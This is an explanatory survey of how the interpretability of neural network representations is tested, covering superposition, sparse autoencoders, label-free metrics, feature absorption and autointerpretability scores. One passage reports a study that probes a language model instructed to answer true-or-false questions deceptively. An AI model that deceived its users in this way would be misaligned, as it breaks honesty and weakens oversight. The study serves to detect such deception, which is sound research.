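# Proxy Measures, Concept Annotations and Probes as Tests of Interpretable Representations

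## What it means to test whether a representation is interpretable

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input, and researchers call its numbers activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers stand for. When researchers call a representation interpretable, they mean, roughly, that its parts correspond to things a person can name. This empirical claim is hard to test because training sets the network's weights automatically, and nobody records what the resulting activations are for.

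### Neurons, concepts and directions

A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped belly" or "text in French". A unit is one coordinate of a representation that someone proposes to interpret. The obvious choice of unit is the neuron, a single position in a layer's list of activations, and the simplest arrangement would be one neuron per concept.

Some neurons respond to one kind of thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the same classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English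 dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

The usual explanation, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks store concepts as directions. A layer with *d* neurons produces an activation vector in *d*-dimensional space, and each concept has a direction in that space, which may involve many neurons. If two concepts are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states the hypothesis a little more loosely, with each concept occupying a linear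 subspace that may have more than one dimension.

A *d*-dimensional space has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if Korean text has the direction (0.5, 0.87), web requests (0.5, −0.87) and citations (−1, 0). The first neuron's activation is 0.5 for both Korean text and web requests, so it looks polysemantic when examined alone. The concepts can still be recovered by taking the dot product of the activation vector with each concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. For a Korean passage, this gives 1 for Korean and 0 for the other two. The method works less well when concepts occur together. A passage with both Korean and a web request produces the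 vector (1, 0), which gives only 0.5 for each. Superposition therefore works best when concepts are sparse, with few present at once, and in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on synthetic data, it appeared as the inputs became sparser.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several concepts. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four concepts that never occur together, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires on only one concept, the network predicts that concept's word correctly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two of the four, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Responding to two concepts therefore gives the lower loss, and by their account this involves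 no superposition.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple network that researchers train, without labels, on the activations of a more complex network, in the hope of finding the latter's concept directions. The SAE's encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ) for each of a large set of latents, where w, b and c are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction belonging to latent i. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and λ controls the trade-off between them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs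 this way on a layer of 512 neurons and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reviews later designs, which mostly change how sparsity is achieved. Some keep only the K largest latents and drop the penalty.

That objective doesn't refer to concepts or to what the network goes on to do with x. It also doesn't determine a unique dictionary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE latents are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity.

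Sparse descriptions do not require SAEs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B picks a verb that agrees with its subject. They kept about 200 neurons, fixed the others at their average values, and found that the model's preference for the correct verb form was almost intact. SAE latents gave no real advantage in sparsity. This result shows that the behaviour depends on few neurons, but it does not establish whether a person could describe each of them.

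### Describable, present, used

The word "interpretable" often covers three separate claims. The first is that a unit is easy to describe, meaning that somebody can say in a few words when it is active. The second is that a concept is present in the representation, so that a suitable readout could recover it from the activations. The third is that the network uses the concept, so that altering it in the representation would change what the network does.

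Suppose a neuron in a bird classifier fires exactly when the photograph shows a striped belly, but every weight leading out of it is zero. The neuron is easy to describe, and the concept is present because it can be read off that neuron. But the network doesn't use the neuron, so deleting it would change no output.

A model can also represent a concept without having an easily described neuron for it. Bricken and colleagues searched their language model for neurons that had Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated them most strongly. They found only one, and just one of its 20 examples contained Arabic script. Yet one of their latents tracked Arabic script closely.

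Presence and use can also differ in trained networks. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus a summary vector from which it produces the answer. In the final layers, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could tell the count from the vector of a single object patch with over 90% accuracy. But replacing that vector with its counterpart from an image with a different count left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate, yet the replacement could change a prediction of 1 to 2, so low probe accuracy doesn't rule out use. The study tested one network on artificial images, with 20 image pairs for the replacements, so it shows that presence and use can differ but not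 how often they do.

A network can carry information it doesn't use, sometimes because that information comes along with the input. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Whether a network uses the information it carries can also depend on the training objective. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a learned model of a physical system. A linear readout recovered energy almost perfectly from the model's activations, but changing the value along that energy direction affected the model's next-step prediction no more than a change along a random direction. Under a different training objective, the same direction did drive the output.

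SAE latents need the same scrutiny. Bricken and colleagues warn that an SAE trained only on activations might pick up structure in the data that has no bearing on what the network does. When they subtracted the contribution of their Arabic latent, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, got less reassuring results with a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked latents by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing latents that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. When they ranked latents on one half of the statements and tested on the other,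 the gap shrank, with 12% of answers flipped for latents high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only on the probe's list. The model probably does use the probe-only latents, but weakly.

Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, so a clear effect from removing a component may still leave its function unknown. They also point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for the removal, so the measured effect depends on those parts too.

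### No list to check against

The ideal test would compare a network's units with the features it actually computes with. Nobody has a list of those features for a trained network, and it isn't clear that one exists. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks fundamentally consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating synthetic inputs from features they had chosen, but they acknowledged that it is unclear what carries over to real networks.

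A test on a real network therefore needs a proxy measure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, who built the SAE Bench evaluation suite, argue that the field measured and optimised sparsity because it lacked ground-truth labels. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single satisfactory metric without finding one. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead combined visual inspection with counts of how often latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models.

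The problem is older than SAEs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they divide evaluations by who takes part and in what task:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts experts to work on a real task. Doctors might make diagnoses with the help of a system's explanations, and the experimenter would compare the results with those of doctors who had explanations from other people.
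- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output from an explanation and an input.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Some formal property, such as sparsity, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The last kind takes little time or money, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once somebody has validated the stand-in, for example through human-grounded experiments. They also allow it for methods that are not yet mature and where experiments on people would be unethical. A researcher who claims a method is more interpretable because its results are sparser than a rival's needs an earlier experiment showing that people understand sparser results more easily. Without that experiment, the comparison still shows which results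 are sparser, but we can only guess whether they are more interpretable.

Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which latents align with concepts that people understand. They test this by comparing latents with concept annotations, which are labels that record whether a concept is present in each input. They contrast this test with "proxy metrics", which do not measure that alignment. But they also call the annotations a scalable proxy for human judgement, and the test is functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification because it does not require anyone to look at a latent. It measures interpretability more directly than sparsity does, but it still needs to be checked against human judgement.

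### Precision, recall and F1

Comparing a latent with annotations requires only counting. Suppose 10 of 50 passages are in French, and a latent fires on 8 passages, 6 of them French. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of French passages on which the latent fires, 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67. It is often quicker to calculate F1 as twice the number of correct firings divided by the sum of all firings and all French passages, 12/(8 + 10).

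Accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1. The latent is right on 44 of the 50 passages (88%), but a latent that never fires is right on 40 (80%), despite having an F1 of zero. F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how common the concept is. A latent that fires on every passage has a precision of 0.20, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. If 25 of the 50 passages were in French, the same useless latent would have an F1 of 0.67, equal to that of the fairly good latent above.

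The scores also depend on how active a latent must be to count as firing. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of Bricken and colleagues, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent is active, so the latent's precision is 0.81 if any activity counts. The share is 25% among tokens where the latent is barely active and 98% among those where it is strongly active. A higher threshold would therefore raise precision, but recall could only stay level or fall. Recall is already imperfect because the latent did not fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-". A different Arabic latent fired on exactly those instances, so a dictionary can still represent a concept where one of its latents fails to fire.

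## Measures computed without any labels

Researchers compute most published SAE measures from the activations, the reconstructions and the dictionary alone, so these measures, unlike precision, recall and F1, don't require labelled inputs. Each is related to interpretability through an assumption that the measure doesn't test.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Explained variance, written R², compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

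R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that returns the mean for every input. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Some researchers divide L0 by the size of the dictionary. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) does this, so an SAE with an average of 100 active latents out of 12,288 has a sparsity of 0.0081 in its tables.

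A small reconstruction error can still hurt a network's performance if it affects something the network relies on. Researchers therefore run the network with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its loss rises. If H is the normal loss and H\* the loss with reconstructions, the rise is H\* − H. Karvonen and colleagues report a rescaled version called loss recovered, (H\* − H₀)/(H − H₀), where H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose a language model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with reconstructions and 9.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is 5.8/6.0, or about 97%. This percentage is high mainly because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. The rise of 0.2 with reconstructions still lowers the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens by about 18%.

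### The geometry of the dictionary

Coherence is the largest similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, max |dᵢ·dⱼ| for i ≠ j, with every direction scaled to length 1. Researchers want it to be low, partly because near-duplicate directions waste space and partly because, under a common version of the linear representation hypothesis, concepts have nearly perpendicular directions.

A dictionary can have low coherence without having learned anything. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, using three SAE designs, three vision networks and three image datasets. For the plain ReLU design, coherence was the same on all three datasets, at 0.3146 for the network with 384-dimensional activations and 0.2111 for both networks with 768-dimensional activations. Training on different data would be unlikely to produce identical values. A set of 12,288 random directions would have a coherence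 of roughly 0.3 in 384 dimensions and 0.2 in 768. The scores therefore probably reflect the random starting weights, and an untrained dictionary could have matched them.

Another geometric measure, centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), shows whether inputs that are close together in activation space stay close together in the latents. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the activation vectors of inputs i and j, minus the average of i's dot products with all inputs. Let Lᵢⱼ be the same quantity for the latents. Then A(K, L) is the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over the pairs in which j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both spaces, and

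CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) · A(L, L))

The score is 1 when the latents keep the same neighbours and relative similarities. It cannot show whether any single latent is interpretable, because rotating the latent vectors mixes all the latents together but doesn't change any distance or dot product, so the score stays the same.

### Similarity among the inputs

The monosemanticity score does apply to single latents. It measures how similar the images are that activate a latent. Chiaburu and colleagues compute it as

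MS = Σ ãᵢ ãⱼ Sᵢⱼ / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of images, the sum runs over all pairs of different images, ãᵢ is the latent's activation on image i (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two images according to a separate vision network.

With this denominator, a latent that fires rarely gets a low score however pure it is. If a latent is active on 20 of 100 images, only 380 of the 9,900 ordered pairs contribute, so its score can't exceed 0.04. This probably matters in practice. The three SAE designs that Chiaburu and colleagues tested had about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their latents active. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, the densest design had the highest monosemanticity score and the sparsest had the lowest. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) describes the score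 as a weighted mean. A weighted mean would divide by the total weight Σ ãᵢãⱼ, which would remove the penalty on rare latents.

Filus and Pokuciński's own objection is that the score depends on the separate vision network, because some networks give nearly all images similar vectors. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A latent that fired on images at random would therefore score about 0.52 as a weighted mean with CLIP, and about 0.07 with DINOv3. They found that CLIP gave the highest scores throughout and DINOv3 the lowest.

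The Tversky Monosemanticity Score is an alternative that needs no second network. It represents each image i by the set Bᵢ of latents that are active on it, where a latent counts as active if it exceeds its average activation in training. The similarity of two images is the overlap of their sets, |Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| / |Bᵢ ∪ Bⱼ|, and a latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. The idea is that a latent for bird wings will tend to fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while a latent for several unrelated things will fire alongside different latents in different images.

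Filus and Pokuciński tested the new score on 54 SAEs with a set of natural images. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation between the new and older scores across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Latents with high new scores also tended to fire on images whose activation vectors varied less. The new score helped identify a bad latent that the older one missed. This latent fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food, and its new score was 0.05, compared with about 0.3 on the older one.

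They also trained a classifier on the latents, deleted the latents that mattered most for a given class, and recorded the drop in accuracy for that class. Accuracy dropped more for SAEs with higher average scores. When they deleted a single latent, the correlation between score and drop was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The older score had a higher correlation for DINOv3 and BLIP2 (0.88 and 0.82) and a lower one for CLIP (0.72). These correlations are hard to interpret because the SAEs differed in how many latents could be active. With fewer active latents, each one carries more of the information about an image, so deleting it would reduce accuracy more even if it were no easier to understand.

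Another problem for the new score is that it fell during training for the SAEs built on BLIP2. Filus and Pokuciński see this as a sign that latents develop in phases. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, treats a systematic decline during training as evidence that a metric measures something other than quality.

### Two dictionaries for 100 images

A less interpretable dictionary can get better scores, as a small example shows. Suppose a vision network has two perpendicular directions of length 1, a for "animal" and d for "dog". Of 100 images, 40 show dogs and have the activation vector a + d, because every dog is an animal. Another 20 show other animals and have the vector a. The remaining 40 show no animal and have the zero vector.

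Dictionary 1 has an "animal" latent with direction a and a "dog" latent with direction d. Dictionary 2 has a latent for "animal that is not a dog", also with direction a, and a latent for "dog and animal together" with direction (a + d)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives the direction length 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every image perfectly.

On a dog image, dictionary 1 uses two latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. Dictionary 2 uses one latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The two dictionaries have the same L0 and L1 penalty on every other image. Mean L0 is (40 × 2 + 20 × 1)/100 = 1.0 for dictionary 1 and (40 + 20)/100 = 0.6 for dictionary 2. The mean L1 penalty is 1.0 for dictionary 1 and about 0.77 for dictionary 2. Since neither makes any reconstruction error, dictionary 2 has the lower training objective for any positive weight on the penalty. However, dictionary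 2 has no "animal" latent, which comparing its latents with labels would reveal.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this failure "feature absorption". A general latent doesn't activate on some cases because a more specific latent already covers them. Absorption depends on the specific concept implying the general one. If "dog" could occur without "animal", dictionary 2 would have to reconstruct d by subtracting a from a + d, which it can't do because latent activations can't be negative.

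The other measures give mixed results on the same example. In the table, the latent scores are averaged over each dictionary's two latents, and the similarity of two images is the cosine between their activation vectors. The CKNNA values hold for at most 19 neighbours per image, with ties broken the same way in both spaces.

| Measure | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
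| Explained variance | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Rise in the network's loss | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Mean L0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Dictionary 2 |
| Mean L1 penalty | 1.0 | 0.77 | Dictionary 2 |
| Coherence | 0 | 0.71 | Dictionary 1 |
| CKNNA | 1 | 0.99 | Dictionary 1 |
| Monosemanticity score, weighted mean | 0.93 | 1 | Dictionary 2 |
| Monosemanticity score, divided by all pairs | 0.23 | 0.10 | Dictionary 1 |
| Tversky Monosemanticity Score | 0.89 | 1 | Dictionary 2 |

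The weighted monosemanticity score and the Tversky score both penalize the "animal" latent because images of dogs and other animals are less alike than images of dogs alone. They will penalize any general concept for the same reason. Dividing by all pairs reverses the result, but only because the "animal" latent is active on more images. Coherence identifies the right dictionary here, but this depends on the network's own directions being perpendicular. If the directions for "dog" and "animal" overlapped, the correct dictionary would have high coherence too.

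Absorption also happens when an SAE learns its own dictionary. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not fire when the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent was the sum of the two features' directions.

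In a language model, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE latent that fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on the token "short". Another latent, which fired on variants of the word "short", fired there instead. It had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so its contribution was similar. Deleting this latent reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but deleting it had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. They found this kind of absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

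### From a good score to an interpretable representation

Researchers who cite high explained variance and low L0 as evidence of interpretability assume that the network stores concepts as directions, with few active at once. They also assume that the sparsest dictionary that reconstructs the activations well recovers those directions, and that the directions stand for concepts people recognise.

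A network sometimes stores concepts as sparse directions, as with the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied. But Chiaburu and colleagues point to work describing concepts that are not linearly separable, that need subspaces of different dimensions, or that interact with one another. Good reconstruction doesn't show that a network stores concepts as sparse directions, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct activations with any structure. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by having one latent for each, but it would be a lookup table and would explain nothing. Dictionary 2 is a small lookup table, with one latent for each of the two different non-zero activation vectors that the 100 images produce.

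Under some conditions, the sparsest good reconstruction must recover the concepts. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, restate a classic result that depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If at most s concepts are active at once and the spark is greater than 2s, the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its directions. Part of the reason is that two different descriptions of the same vector would together use at most 2s directions. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of those directions that equals zero, which the spark condition rules out.

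For example, the three directions for Korean text, web requests and citations in two-dimensional space have a spark of 3, because any two of them are independent but all three together are not. A spark of 3 is enough if only one concept occurs at a time, but not if two can occur together.

The theorem also assumes that every combination of s concepts can occur. This fails when one concept implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", so the theorem doesn't cover a dictionary that contains both. The models that SAEs usually fit don't include the spark condition, so Squires and Ravikumar say these models lack the guarantee, although a researcher can check for uniqueness after training. They also cite experiments in which the same SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting points, learned very different latents.

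Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. They use the term "proxy gaming" for cases where researchers report that an SAE has found the network's concepts because its latents are sparse, its reconstructions are accurate and its automated explanations score well. This evidence shows only that the SAE does well on its training objective. Several sparse factorisations can reach similar values of that objective, so a low value doesn't show that the SAE found the right one. The concepts are identifiable only if every equally good solution yields the same latents, apart from their order and scale.

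If an encoder mixes its latents in any reversible way and the decoder undoes the mixing, the reconstruction stays the same, so reconstruction alone cannot determine which latents are correct. The sparsity penalty removes much of this ambiguity, because mixing the latents usually makes more of them active. The objection to SAEs is therefore that some ambiguity remains, and how much remains is an empirical question. Absorption is a separate problem, in which the wrong dictionary scores clearly better on the objective than the right one.

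Researchers met the same difficulty before SAEs became popular, when they were trying to learn disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows one factor behind the data, such as an object's shape or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without supervision unless the models and the data both satisfy further assumptions. For example, if two factors are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new quantities that are also independent and standard normal, so we can't tell from the data which pair is the original.

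Their experiments may be more relevant to SAEs than their proof, because the proof allows for further assumptions, such as sparsity. The methods they tested achieved the properties that their training objectives encouraged, but without supervision there seemed to be no way to identify which trained models were well disentangled. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that disentanglement metrics did not always agree.

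Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for data in which concepts vary enough to be told apart. One method they describe trains on pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Pairs could help with the dog and animal example, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the activation vector by d alone.

Even if an SAE recovered exactly the directions a network uses, people might not recognise them. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees that a large, sparse and nearly perpendicular dictionary will match human concepts. Joshi and colleagues add that a network may have structure for which people have no words yet. The similarity scores come closer to testing whether people would recognise the directions, since a latent whose top images have nothing in common is unlikely to stand for a nameable concept.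 But images can score as similar under a vision network or an SAE even when no one can say what they share.

These measures mostly did not agree with one another across the 27 SAEs of Chiaburu and colleagues, as they should if they all tracked interpretability. The only correlations stronger than 0.6 were among sparsity, coherence and a measure of how far the directions lie from real activations. Sparser SAEs also had higher coherence, although the linear representation hypothesis suggests they should have lower. I would not put much weight on this result, because each SAE design had its own nearly fixed level of sparsity, and the low coherence of the densest design probably came from its starting weights.

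### What the measures do well

Explained variance and L0 take little compute because they require only one pass of stored activations through the SAE. They need no labels, so researchers can use them on any layer and any dataset.

Label-free measures also detect failed training. An SAE with an explained variance near zero has captured almost nothing about the activations, even if its latents look interpretable. L0 can reveal failures that explained variance doesn't. The plain ReLU SAEs of Chiaburu and colleagues had an explained variance of 0.93 to 0.99, but about half of their 12,288 latents were active on each image patch, so their descriptions weren't sparse in any useful sense.

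L0 is also needed to compare SAEs fairly on other measures. Karvonen and colleagues found that many evaluations correlate strongly with sparsity, so they recommend comparing SAE designs across a range of L0 values. Otherwise an apparent improvement might only reflect a different number of active latents.

Reconstruction error also has very little noise. Chanin scored four SAEs at 28 points during training, and no other metric separated them as clearly and steadily. In a harder comparison of four similar variants, each trained from three random starting points, only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that could be confidently distinguished from chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction metrics. Chanin warns that a metric this reliable can still measure the wrong thing, because any arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would also give consistent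 results.

Karvonen and colleagues consider the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for evaluating an SAE. In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, did slightly worse than other designs on this trade-off but substantially better at separating concepts. A researcher who chose a design by sparsity and reconstruction alone would have rejected the Matryoshka SAEs.

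## Scores from written explanations and human raters

One way to test a unit is to describe in words what it responds to and check how well the description predicts when it fires. This comes closer to human understanding than the measures in the previous section, none of which requires anyone to say what a latent responds to. Language models usually write the description and check it, and the result is an autointerpretability score.

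### From activations to a score

The method goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the older model GPT-2. It has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some passages on which the unit fires strongly, together with the activations. The explainer writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
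3. Give a language model, the simulator, the explanation and some new passages without the activations. The simulator predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Bills and colleagues made the comparison with a correlation, now known as the simulation score. If aₜ is the real activation on token t, pₜ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens in the test, then

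r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

For example, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score is 0.97. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, so the simulator only has to get the relative strengths right.

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI described a simpler test, detection, in which the language model reads whole passages and identifies which ones activate the latent. For each latent, the group used 50 passages that activate it, five from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 20 random passages that don't. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two sets, so guessing gives 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model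 checks whether the marks are in the right places.

EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The average of its detection and fuzzing scores had only a moderate correlation (0.61) with the simulation score. Karvonen and colleagues use a version of detection in SAE Bench, but they note that it is often hard to tell SAE designs apart by their automated scores.

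### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages contain "stop", and the latent fires on 20 of them, 15 with "don't" and 5 with "won't". Suppose also that its ten strongest firings all come after "don't".

The explanation now makes the predictions, so precision is the share of predicted firings that occur, and recall is the share of actual firings that the explanation predicts. Precision and recall are swapped relative to the earlier example of the French latent, but F1 is unchanged. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on a test of the ten strongest firings and ten random passages where the latent does not fire, assuming that the language model applies each explanation perfectly.

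| Explanation | Passages covered | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| "stop" | 100 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 100% in 92% of draws |
| "stop" after "don't" | 15 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 100% |

The broad explanation makes a mistake only if the test includes one of the 80 silent passages that contain "stop". There are 9,980 silent passages, so ten random ones will include one of these only about 8% of the time. The narrow explanation does well because the test has no weak firings. Drawing the ten firing passages at random from all 20 would reveal its error, since a quarter of them contain "won't". No change this simple would reveal the broad explanation's error, because random text rarely contains near misses. EleutherAI tried to find near misses by taking passages that activate latents with similar directions,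 but similar latents can fire on the same passage, and its method did not fully account for this.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured how often these mistakes occur. They took 300 of the GPT-4 explanations that Bills and colleagues had published, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them among the top 0.6% of neurons. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fit each explanation, then checked whether the neuron fired. To test recall, they searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation.

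Mean precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the GPT-4 explanations were informative. But the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. This may be partly due to the narrow range of simulation scores, since every explanation scored at least 0.8, but within this top group a higher score did not indicate a more accurate explanation. Precision also depends on how the test sentences are written.

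The choice of test inputs matters more than the choice of correlation as a measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two checks to 18 metrics. The first removes a random half of the correct concept labels for a neuron, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The second returns to the original correct labels and doubles the number of positive labels by adding random false ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The score from a reliable metric should fall in both cases.

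Adding false labels never lowered recall, and removing true labels lowered precision for only 46% of neurons. F1 fell for at least 93% of neurons in both tests. With a uniform sample of inputs, the ordinary correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons in both tests. When half the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons.

They also tested neurons with known concepts, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how reliably each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation got 0.88 on a uniform sample and 0.66 on a mixture of top and random inputs. Rank correlation on the same kind of mixture, which Bricken and colleagues had used for their SAE, got only 0.34.

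An SAE latent that fires on one token in 10,000 may not fire at all in a uniform sample of ordinary size, which is probably why researchers include the top inputs. They could keep these inputs and weight the results by how common each kind of input is, but they would still need many passages where the latent does not fire to measure precision.

The way researchers build a test can reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents. The passages on which a latent fired were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the middle token was nearly always among the correct marks. Chen found that answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the explanation, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read it.

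The stored tests did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the incorrect marks were instead in random positions, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, which is not clearly higher than the language models' accuracy. The published simulation tests have a similar flaw, since they list the five strongest passages first. Across 400 neurons, predicting activity on every token of those five passages gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. However, Chen chose this rule after seeing the data.

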